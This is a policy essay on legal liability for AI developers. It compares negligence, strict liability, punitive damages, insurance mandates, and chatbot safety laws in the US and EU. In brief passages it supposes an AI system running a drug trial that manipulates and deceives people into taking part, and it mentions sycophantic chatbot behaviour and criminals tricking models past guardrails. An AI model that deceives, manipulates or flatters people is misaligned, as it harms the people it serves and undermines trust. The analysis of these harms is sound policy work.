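Weil argues that under current American law, a developer is clearly liable only if it left out a well-established precaution that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the injury. Suppose a company runs all the standard safety tests, and a criminal then tricks the model into running an enormous internet scam. The company probably owes nothing, even if its engineers knew that the guardrails were unlikely to work. Researchers still don't know how to make advanced models reliably safe, so a model can be dangerous even if its developer follows every best practice. Sometimes the right precaution is to delay the release until better techniques exist, but negligence law rarely requires that.

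Weil therefore argues that courts should apply strict liability to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They would do this by treating its development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil answers the objection that this would slow innovation by arguing that liability slows a company down only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, and that society should then want it to slow down.

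Courts may not accept the comparison. The law reserves this category for uncommon activities, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it could conceivably cover frontier development, because only a few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But they say courts are reluctant to add activities to the category, and typically don't apply the rule to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its possession.

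The Future of Life Institute wants legislatures to impose strict liability instead of waiting for judges to do so. Its bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only when they cause catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The harm can come from a single event or accumulate over any 12-month period. On that wording, 100 deaths spread across the country over a year might qualify, but each family would still have to show that the model caused the death.

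Van der Merwe and colleagues make a more limited claim. They give tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, an important but "subsidiary" role, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. But when they wrote, the United States had almost no rules for frontier AI, and they argue that lawsuits can fill such a gap because everyone already has a duty to take reasonable care. If a company releases a model without checking how criminals could misuse it, and someone uses it to build a destructive computer worm, a court could plausibly hold the company liable without any new law.

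Supporters of liability would keep lawsuits even after regulators start setting rules. Courts judge each case on its facts after the harm, so nobody has to update a rulebook every time the technology changes. An industry may also find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency. And a company that has met every rule still has a reason to do more, because courts usually treat compliance as evidence, but not conclusive proof, that the company took enough care.

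They doubt liability partly because it is slow. A tort case can take years or even decades, and most viable claims settle, so few produce a ruling from which other companies can learn what the law requires. They also worry that liability's effect depends on each company's own estimate of the risk. The developers most eager to release will tend to be those that think their models are safest, including those that are wrong. In the worked example, a company that bore 100% of the harm but believed the guardrail would prevent 10 harms instead of 50 would expect to spend $200 million to save $100 million, and would leave it out.

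Lawsuits could eventually correct that mistake. A company that pays for 100 injuries a year learns a lot about what its product does, partly from victims it would never have found on its own. But when the risk is a single catastrophe, a company learns nothing from lawsuits until after it happens.

Weil also concedes that no one would be entitled to sue over the spread of misinformation, and that even a fully liable developer will spend too little on safety research if much of the benefit goes to others.

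### Multiplying damages when most victims never sue

Courts could make up for the victims who never sue by multiplying damages by 1/q, where q is the share of the harm the company would otherwise pay for. Polinsky and Shavell set out this rule in a 1998 article on punitive damages, which courts award on top of the victim's loss to punish or deter. If each family's harm is $10 million and q is 5%, each family that wins would receive $200 million, of which $190 million would be punitive. Five families would win each year, so the company would pay $1 billion a year, equal to the harm it caused.

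Under this rule, the size of the award depends on the company's chance of escaping liability, not on how badly it behaved. Polinsky and Shavell therefore saw no need for punitive damages after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because a spill of that size was certain to be noticed and traced to the ship's owner.

In most American states, however, a jury can award punitive damages only for especially bad conduct, such as malice or recklessness, so a company that merely skipped a worthwhile guardrail may not have to pay them. The US Supreme Court has also limited the size of these awards under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it overturned $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that owed a couple $1 million in compensation. The Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be lawful, and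 that the limit may be one to one when the compensation is already substantial.

In the worked example, the required ratio is 19 to 1. If one victim in 20 still wins, lower ratios would have the following effects under strict liability.

| Ratio of punitive to compensatory damages | Payment per successful case | Share of harm borne | Company's net result from the guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punitive damages | $10 million | 5% | loses $175 million |
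| 1 to 1 | $20 million | 10% | loses $150 million |
| 7 to 1 | $80 million | 40% | breaks even |
| 9 to 1 | $100 million | 50% | gains $50 million |
| 19 to 1 | $200 million | 100% | gains $300 million |

A company facing awards at 9 to 1 would install the guardrail, even though it would pay for only half the harm. But $10 million for a death is substantial compensation, and if courts limited the ratio to 1 to 1, installing the guardrail would still lose the company money.

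The Utah court in *State Farm* had defended the award partly because the company would face punishment in only one case in 50,000, which is close to Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning. The Supreme Court said this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. But it also repeated an earlier remark that a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages might be necessary when an injury is hard to detect.

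*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a more direct obstacle. An Oregon jury awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, after her lawyer asked jurors to think about how many other smokers in the state had died. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people who are not parties to the case. A multiplier of 20 comes very close to doing this, because one family's case makes the company pay for 19 families who never sued. The Court made no exception for damages meant to deter, which is how an economist could defend the multiplier. It did allow jurors to consider harm to others when judging how blameworthy the company was. The limits can also be looser in practice than they sound. The Oregon Supreme Court upheld the $79.5 million again on other grounds, and in 2009 the US Supreme Court let the award stand.

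A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by writing a damages multiplier into a statute, as Congress did with triple damages in antitrust cases. But if a company would otherwise pay for 5% of the harm it causes, tripling the damages would raise that share to only 15%.

Whoever sets the multiplier has to estimate q, but the multiplier would also change q. An award of $200 million would tempt many more families to sue. If 20 of the 100 families won instead of five, the company would pay $4 billion a year for $1 billion of harm, unless courts noticed and cut the multiplier from 20 to five. A company that paid four times the harm might withdraw a product that was worth having.

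Weil wants to use punitive damages for another purpose, to make companies pay for the risk of catastrophes that would bankrupt them. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company could afford to compensate the victims. But the case would also show that the system deceives people in ways nobody intended, which could have led to something much worse in other circumstances. Weil would also charge the company for that larger risk, because no court could collect after the catastrophe.

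Whether this can work depends on how many such near misses come before each catastrophe. The company with $50 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe creates an expected harm of $1 billion a year. If it has one near miss a year, or 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages of $1 billion each time would cover the whole expected harm. If near misses come once a century, or 10 for every catastrophe, each would require damages of $100 billion, twice what the company owns. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that if near misses prove rare, the country may need to consider a regulator that approves models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

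*Philip Morris* is a problem for this proposal too. The Court said jurors weighing the harm that might have happened should consider the potential harm to the plaintiff, but most of the people endangered by a near miss would not be parties to the lawsuit.

### Compulsory insurance

Higher damages don't help when a company can't pay them. The usual remedy is to require such companies, called judgment-proof, to carry liability insurance, which they have little reason to buy voluntarily.

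Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets sells an AI agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the start-up can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the probability would cost the start-up $2 million a year and save it only $250,000. If the law required the start-up to carry $1 billion of liability insurance, the premium would be $10 million a year, leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit. Installing the safeguard would cut the premium to $5 million, which is a saving of $5 million a year for the same $2 million.

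Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes this as bringing expected losses forward and spreading them over time. The company pays every year for an accident that may never happen, so the risk affects its decisions now.

The example assumes that the insurer can see the safeguard. If the insurer can't tell a careful start-up from a careless one, it charges each of them $10 million, and the safeguard doesn't lower the premium. The start-up then has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer also pays the $50 million that the start-up would otherwise have at stake. Economists call this effect moral hazard.

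Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. The insurer can make the customer pay part of each loss, monitor its operations, require particular safeguards or refuse coverage. Some insurers have also paid for safety research. But critics have found that some insurers charged too little in order to win market share, and that others encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

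Trout concludes that insurers can do most about large, infrequent accidents that hurt people who aren't customers. When a product hurts its own users, market pressure already gives the company some reason to prevent the harm, so insurance adds less. Insurance is therefore a more promising remedy for AI catastrophes than for harm from companion chatbots. Even for catastrophes, Trout doubts that the right kind of insurer will appear without a law. Trout recommends that a few large developers insure against catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, and that developers be forbidden from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout has a professional interest in the question as an employee of an AI underwriting company, though according to the article the company did not fund the research.

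Van der Merwe and colleagues are less sure, because insurers typically cap what they will pay and may find it impossible to price a risk that is both unprecedented and deeply uncertain. The example above avoided the pricing problem by assuming that everyone knew the probability was 1%.

According to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), some insurers have tried to exclude certain AI-related incidents from their policies, while others sell new AI cover, most of it limited to specific types of risk. Many AI losses still fall under ordinary liability and cyber insurance. An exclusion can be hard to apply if nobody can prove that AI was involved, for example in writing the malware behind a cyberattack.

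The largest developers can't buy as much insurance as they want. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had less insurance than its potential litigation might require. Some AI companies have considered "self-insuring" with investors' money, but this would do little about the judgment-proof problem because the company still couldn't pay more than it has. The shortage may ease with time. Cyber insurance also began without reliable data, and insurers became more willing to sell it as incidents accumulated.

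### The AI LEAD Act

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, and a victim can use product liability law only if it is. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that judges are beginning to treat AI systems as products, and cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot developer go ahead.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question nationally. It would let people sue a developer in federal court on four grounds:

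- careless design
- careless failure to give adequate instructions or warnings
- breach of an express promise about the product
- a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous

The last ground would apply even to a developer that took all possible care. Lawyers call this strict liability, but it is narrower than the economists' version because the victim still has to prove a defect. If a company installs a good guardrail and 50 harms happen anyway, it could argue that the product was not defective and, if it succeeds, owe nothing, as it would under negligence.

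In a case about careless design, the victim would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect, without proof of a specific one, from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause. Emotional distress and psychological anguish would count as harm, and developers could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights. Successful plaintiffs could recover reasonable legal fees, which would help people like Shavell's victim, who doesn't sue because a lawsuit would cost more than it would win.

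In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley argues that parents should be able to sue an AI company if its product harms their child, just as they can sue the maker of a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings blame chatbots for the deaths of teenagers, when no court had yet held a chatbot maker liable for such a death.

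The bill has not become law. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937* lists the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee as the latest action. PolicyRisk shows that Senators Peter Welch and Angus King have since joined as cosponsors. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a Senate draft that combines similar claims against developers with limits on state AI laws. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) covers a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, which matters for victims who never bought the product. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports on a bill from Hawley and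 Senator Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on a company's own servers. The main exception is free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. A victim must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

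Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. A user who developed psychosis that needed treatment could therefore claim, while one who was only upset by a conversation could not. The AI LEAD Act defines harm more broadly on this point.

The Directive also helps victims obtain evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

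A court also presumes a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. If proof is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

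This could help a family that can't explain why a model encouraged a suicidal user, since few people outside the company could. It would not help the victims in the earlier pollution-like example, because a 2% chance that the product caused a given victim's injury does not make it the likely cause. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees the Directive as part of a wider move to shift some of the burden of proof onto developers. The EU never adopted a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive.

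The Directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product, so a chatbot company might argue that a harmful answer is information and that the software that produced it worked properly. The Directive also may not apply to older chatbots, because the old law still governs products that were on the market before the deadline. But a software update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new law, and courts will have to decide whether putting a new model into an existing app is such a modification.

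A directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, and the 27 member states must pass them by 9 December 2026. They can't make the rules stricter or looser except where the Directive allows it. For example, a company normally isn't liable for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a state may, under certain conditions, make it liable. Compensation for pain and suffering also depends on national law. If a state misses the deadline, a victim there can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. They would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must read in line with the Directive as far as they can, or seek compensation from the state.

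## The case for requiring safeguards in advance

Higher damages change what a company spends on guardrails only if victims sue, win and can collect, while a mandate depends on none of these. If a law required the $200 million guardrail from the worked example, the guardrail would prevent 50 severe harms a year, whether the company would otherwise have paid for 5% of the harm or half of it.

A mandate depends on enforcement. A company that bears 5% of the harm saves $175 million a year by leaving the guardrail out, so if it cares only about profit, it will comply only when the expected fine is larger. If a regulator has a 50% chance of catching the omission each year, the fine has to exceed $350 million. But a missing guardrail is often easy to spot. An inspector can open an account, type a few messages about suicide and see whether the chatbot shows a crisis number. By contrast, measuring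 how many deaths the crisis number prevents could require data from hundreds of millions of users.

### Shavell's four determinants

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two systems on four points:

- whether a public authority or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether injurers could pay for the harm in full
- whether injurers might escape being sued
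- how much each system costs to administer

Sarel applied these tests to ChatGPT and found that only one, the chance of escaping lawsuits, favours regulation. The results are more balanced when the comparison includes small companies, catastrophes and hard-to-trace harms.

A company usually knows its own product best, which generally favours liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, traces the shortcomings of regulation to the regulator's lack of knowledge. Suppose ten companies make chatbots, and each could install a guardrail for $10 million a year. At each of the four companies whose chatbots attract many lonely users, the guardrail would prevent $40 million of harm a year. At each of the other six, whose users mostly want help with coding, it would prevent only $2 million. The regulator can't tell the companies apart, so it has to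 require the guardrail from all of them or none.

| Rule | Companies that install the guardrail | Total cost | Harm prevented | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, companies bear 5% of the harm | none | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Mandate for everyone | 10 | $100 million | $172 million | $72 million |
| Strict liability, companies bear 30% of the harm | 4 | $40 million | $160 million | $120 million |

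Liability works better than the mandate once companies bear more than 25% of the harm, because the four companies that need the guardrail then install it and the other six don't. Below 25%, no company installs it, so the mandate works better, even though it makes six companies pay for a guardrail they don't need. But if only two of the ten companies attracted lonely users, the mandate would cost $100 million to prevent $96 million of harm, and having no rule would be better.

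Companies have less of a knowledge advantage over regulators when a harm is rare. No single company can easily measure a harm that affects one user in five million, but a public authority could combine reports from every company with hospital and death records. The authority may not know what to look for, however. Tran argues that even sophisticated lists of risks can't be relied on to include harms that appear only in real-world use. For example, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before its sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, so a legislator listing required tests the year before would probably have missed the problem too. New York did ban chatbots from flattering minors, but its governor signed that law 18 months after the update.

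A company's ability to pay matters little for the everyday harms of a very large company, but much more for the start-up in the insurance example, which gains $1.75 million a year by leaving out its $2 million safeguard. An expected fine above $1.75 million would change its decision. Even if the regulator caught only one violation in ten, the fine would need to be just over $17.5 million, which the start-up could pay out of its $50 million in assets. Unlike damages, which have to match the harm, a fine only has to outweigh what the company gains by breaking the rule. Shavell lists safety regulation among the remedies for judgment-proof companies, along with minimum asset requirements and criminal liability.

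The same reasoning applies to the company that might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe and would gain nothing from a safeguard that halved the damage. A regulator could still require the safeguard, and society would benefit if it cost less than $500 million a year.

The main reason to require chatbot safeguards in advance is that companies may escape lawsuits over the harm they cause. In the worked example, 19 in 20 victims recover nothing, and the share may be higher when a harm is hard to trace. Courts traditionally require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. In the earlier example, the chance that the product caused any given injury was about 2%, so every victim could sue and lose, and the company would pay nothing for $1 billion of harm. A regulator only has to establish that the product raises the total number of injuries, without identifying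 which people it injured.

Administrative costs are harder to compare. Shavell reports estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run, on average, for every dollar a victim receives. At that rate, if the 50 victims who remained after the guardrail each received $10 million, their cases would cost at least $500 million to run, more than the $300 million a year that society gains from the guardrail. The rate is probably lower for such large claims, since a $10 million case doesn't cost a thousand times as much to argue as a $10,000 one.

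Mandates, however, impose costs on people who were never in danger. If checking a user's age costs 40 cents, checking 500 million users costs $200 million, as much as the guardrail. Regular inspections also cost money, although a few large chatbot makers are much easier to monitor than millions of drivers.

Counting how many of the four points favour each system can be misleading. If victims can't sue successfully, it hardly matters that the company knows its product well and could afford to pay, because the law gives it no reason to use either the knowledge or the money. Shavell suggests in his 1984 article that societies have, broadly speaking, chosen sensibly by leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating significant hazards to health and the environment. Chatbots have features of both. A single death with a complete transcript looks like an ordinary accident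 case, while a small rise in psychosis across a whole population looks more like pollution.

Several scholars of AI law think AI should be treated more like pollution. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes arguments by Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski that advance regulation lets society decide collectively how to design AI systems, and may prevent harm instead of only compensating for it. Scherer adds that AI may be hard to control once it is built, but that this doesn't make its development harder to regulate.

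### Design, process and disclosure rules

American states have written most of the new rules for chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Most bills never become law. Twelve states had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law by July, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

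The tracker sorts the bills' provisions by topic, such as transparency, age checks, content safety and data protection. Grouping them by what a regulator has to know is more useful for judging what it can sensibly require.

| Type of rule | What the company has to do | Example | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design rule | Build in a feature or leave one out | End a child's session after an hour | Which features prevent harm, and what they cost users |
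| Process rule | Follow a procedure for finding and reducing risks | Assess the risks to children before release | Whether the company followed the procedure honestly and competently |
| Disclosure rule | Tell users, the public or officials something | Tell users that they are talking to a machine | Which facts people need, and whether the company's statements are true |

Design rules are the easiest to enforce but the hardest to write well. An inspector can simply time a session to check that it stays within a one-hour limit, but regulators must first decide whether the limit should be one hour or three.

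Process rules leave that decision to the company, which can use what it knows about its own product. But a company that bears 5% of the harm has little reason to look hard for risks it would then have to fix. It could run weak tests, find little and produce a long report. An official would need to know enough about testing to recognise what was missing.

A disclosure rule requires the least knowledge and usually costs the company little, but it helps only if the person who receives the information can act on it. Someone who is becoming delusional may not believe a notice that the chatbot isn't alive.

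### SB 243 and New York's first companion law

New York's AI companion law, the first of the laws described here, took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. It applies to users of all ages. Companies must look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer users who show these signs to a crisis centre, and remind users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). The state attorney general enforces the law, and the fines help pay for suicide prevention.

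California followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since January 1, 2026. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how its maker advertises it, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect SB 243 to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

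For users of all ages, the company must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, and the company must publish the protocol's details online. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it isn't one.

If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are interacting with AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Because these duties apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, a company that never asks users' ages may avoid them.

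SB 243 mixes the three types of rule. The hotline referral is a design rule, the protocol is partly a process rule, and the notices are disclosure rules. The law doesn't set a minimum success rate for the protocol, so a company whose chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one out of 20 conversations with suicidal users might still comply.

From July 1, 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data. A company using the imperfect detector described earlier would report roughly 34 times as many referrals as one with a perfect detector and the same users, so a high count could mean that a company has many suicidal users, or only that its software raises many false alarms. A count near zero from a very large company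 would be more informative.

### Adam's Law

California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, is much more detailed. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after what the statement calls "coaching by ChatGPT". The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

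The final text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) closes the gap SB 243 left for companies that don't ask about age. A company must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. A company that excludes children has to do only two things: check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

Eichen and Leong explain how the age checks will work. Under a separate California law, a phone's operating system will ask for the user's age when they set up an account, and will pass apps a signal that places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. This signal often won't exist for someone who opens a chatbot in a web browser. Without it, the company must meet the standard of a 2024 social media law. The state attorney general is still finishing that law's regulations. The draft regulations accept face scans that estimate age, government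 identification, and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether the user is a minor, but not the user's own statement of their age.

A company that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks to them before it offers a new or substantially modified one. The assessment must summarise the company's test results and explain its methods. If the company used only publicly available tests, it must justify that choice. It must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found.

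The company must look for physical and financial harm, serious invasions of privacy, unlawful discrimination, and severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child". The last phrase could exclude some rare harms. If a chatbot upsets only unusually fragile children, a company could argue that a reasonable child would not have been harmed. The phrase doesn't qualify physical harm, so the assessment should still cover reasonably foreseeable suicide and self-harm among the most vulnerable children.

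Several protections for children must be on by default, and only a parent can change them. The chatbot can't send push notifications or carry memories of earlier conversations into new ones, although the law relaxes the memory rule somewhat for users aged 16 and 17. A session can last no more than one hour, and a child can spend at most two hours a day with the company's companion chatbots. If the child's account isn't linked to a parent's, the defaults can't be changed.

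The law also lists 14 things that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent, including:

- encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or drug use
- discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern
- expressing romantic interest in the child
- encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- using flattery out of proportion to the context

If the company determines a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm exists, it must notify a linked parent, unless doing so would put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. If it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. These records could also help a family that later sues.

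An independent auditor must check each company's compliance every two years, and before a major change that the company's own assessment shows will increase the risk to children. The company sends a summary to the attorney general and publishes a shorter one, but the full report remains confidential. The law contains two versions of the audit section, both with the same dates, and which one applies depends on what happens to another bill, AB 1405.

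| Date | What begins or ends |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Companies must determine users' ages or protect everyone; SB 243's special duties towards known minors end |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, default settings, limits on chatbot behaviour, and restrictions on advertising and data use begin |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for companies' first tests of whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, and for the attorney general to set up a public complaint system |
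| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots |
| January 1, 2032 | The audit exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue ends |

The first two rows show a six-month gap. Adam's Law removes SB 243's break reminders and other duties towards known minors when it takes effect in January, but the duties that replace them don't begin until July. In between, a company could apparently switch off its three-hour reminders without breaking either California law. The crisis protocol stays in force throughout.

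The audit exemption also fits badly with Shavell's second point, since advance checks matter most for small companies that couldn't pay damages. One argument for the exemption is that an audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. Small companies still have to meet the law's other requirements.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. The law doesn't define "affected". If it means every child who used a chatbot without the required settings, the penalty for a negligent violation affecting 35,000 children could reach $175 million, the amount the company in the worked example saves by leaving out its guardrail. If it means only children who were harmed, and five were, the maximum would be $25,000. Injured children can also sue over some violations.

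### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York's newer law relies much more on design rules. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits 12 "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Among other things, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the child
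- present something as its own opinion, or make emotional appeals
- flatter the child
- ask about the child's feelings beyond a direct response to what the child wrote
- use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago

A company can offer these features to a user only after determining, by an approved method, that the user is not a minor. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that either doesn't need government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The law exempts tools for customer service, research or technical help if they can't respond on other topics.

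The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The attorney general can also issue regulations adding new features to the list that simulate companionship or deceive minors. This partly answers Tran's objection because officials can respond to an unexpected harm without waiting for the legislature, although they still have to notice it first.

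California's Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to prevent harmful outputs, so a company that took proper care can defend itself even if its chatbot sometimes flatters a child too much. In this respect the law resembles a negligence rule. New York's text has no such allowance and is closer to strict liability. Language models don't behave identically every time, and a chatbot that talks to a million teenagers will almost certainly flatter some of them. If each flattering message counted as a violation, 7,000 messages could cost the company $175 million. The company might argue that a rare slip isn't a design "feature", and a court would have to decide.

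Writing a list like New York's also requires lawmakers to know a great deal about which behaviour is dangerous. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Suppose a 15-year-old writes that her friends have stopped speaking to her, and the chatbot asks how she is coping. The chatbot's reply may count as a banned question about her feelings or as a direct response to her message.

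The rule on memory could make children less safe. If a boy mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, it appears to forbid the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday, when he asks about the medicines in his parents' bathroom. Adam's Law avoids this problem because its definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe. New York's law has no similar exception, though it leaves the state's earlier crisis-detection law in place.

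### Protection for adults

Most of the new protections apply only to users under 18. The California laws give adults the crisis protocol and a notice if they might mistake the chatbot for a person, while the New York laws give them crisis referrals and a reminder every three hours. None of these laws requires a company to assess the risks to adults before releasing a chatbot, to limit how long adults use it or to stop it from flattering them.

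Lawmakers have some reason to distinguish between children and adults. Adults can usually judge risks better, and many would resent a two-hour limit on a product they use for work. But the argument that companies spend too little on preventing rare harms applies at any age, and a 40-year-old who is becoming delusional may be no better than a teenager at recognising the danger. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning wasn't specific to children.

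Some adults will get the protections too. In California, a company that doesn't check ages must apply the children's settings to everyone, and can relax the time limits only for users it actually knows to be adults. Most large companies will probably prefer to check ages, because they would lose a lot of business if they limited every user's time.

Otherwise, adults have to rely on general law, such as negligence, product liability and consumer protection. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. State officials can bring such cases even if no injured user sues, so these cases reach some harms that private lawsuits would miss. But the states sued only after people had used ChatGPT for years, and a court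 will have to decide how a general ban on deceiving consumers applies to a chatbot.

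## The case for less liability and fewer rules

Damages and mandates both push companies to be cautious, but neither rewards them for helping people. People who favor less of both think this imbalance will make chatbots less useful to distressed users, and sometimes more dangerous. They also doubt that courts and legislatures can tell a useful guardrail from a harmful one.

### Benefits that earn the company nothing

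Chatbots may prevent some deaths as well as contribute to others. A man who is thinking about suicide might talk to a chatbot and feel better the next day. He may not know that the conversation made the difference, and the company receives no payment for helping to keep him alive, although his family could have sued it for $10 million if he had died.

Suppose a company can either let its chatbot talk at length with suicidal users or have it show them a crisis line number and end the chat. The figures below are invented.

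| Response | Deaths prevented per year | Deaths contributed to per year | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversation | 45 | 12 | 33 |
| Crisis number, then end of chat | 5 | 2 | 3 |

On balance, the long conversations save 30 more lives a year. They also contribute to 10 more deaths, which is $100 million of harm at $10 million per death. Suppose users like them enough to bring the company an extra $20 million a year.

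| Share of harm borne | Extra damages from long conversations | Company's net result from offering them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | gains $15 million |
| 20% | $20 million | breaks even |
| 40% | $40 million | loses $20 million |
| 100% | $100 million | loses $80 million |

Under strict liability, a company that bears more than 20% of the harm will switch to the crisis number, and 30 more people a year will die. In the earlier worked example, the company installed its guardrail only if it bore more than 40% of the harm. Damages high enough to get that guardrail installed would therefore also end these conversations.

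More generally, let B be the benefit of a feature and b the share of it that the company receives, while H is the harm and q the share of harm borne. Leaving aside running costs, society is better off with the feature if B is greater than H. The company will offer it if

bB > qH

The company makes the right choice if b and q are equal, even if both are small. In the example, the long conversations prevent 40 more deaths, a benefit of $400 million, and the company receives 5% of that. If it also bears 5% of the harm, it will choose correctly. If it bore all the harm but still received only 5% of the benefit, it would drop any feature whose benefits were less than 20 times its harms.

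This is a good reason to worry about full liability, but it applies only to decisions about what to offer. When a company decides how much to spend on making its product safer, it pays the whole cost of the work but, under low liability, only part of the damages. Suppose $10 million of extra training would halve the 12 deaths without making the conversations less helpful. Society would gain a net $50 million, but a company that paid 5% of the damages would save only $3 million, so it wouldn't pay for the training. Low liability would preserve the helpful conversations, but it would also allow six deaths that the training would have prevented.

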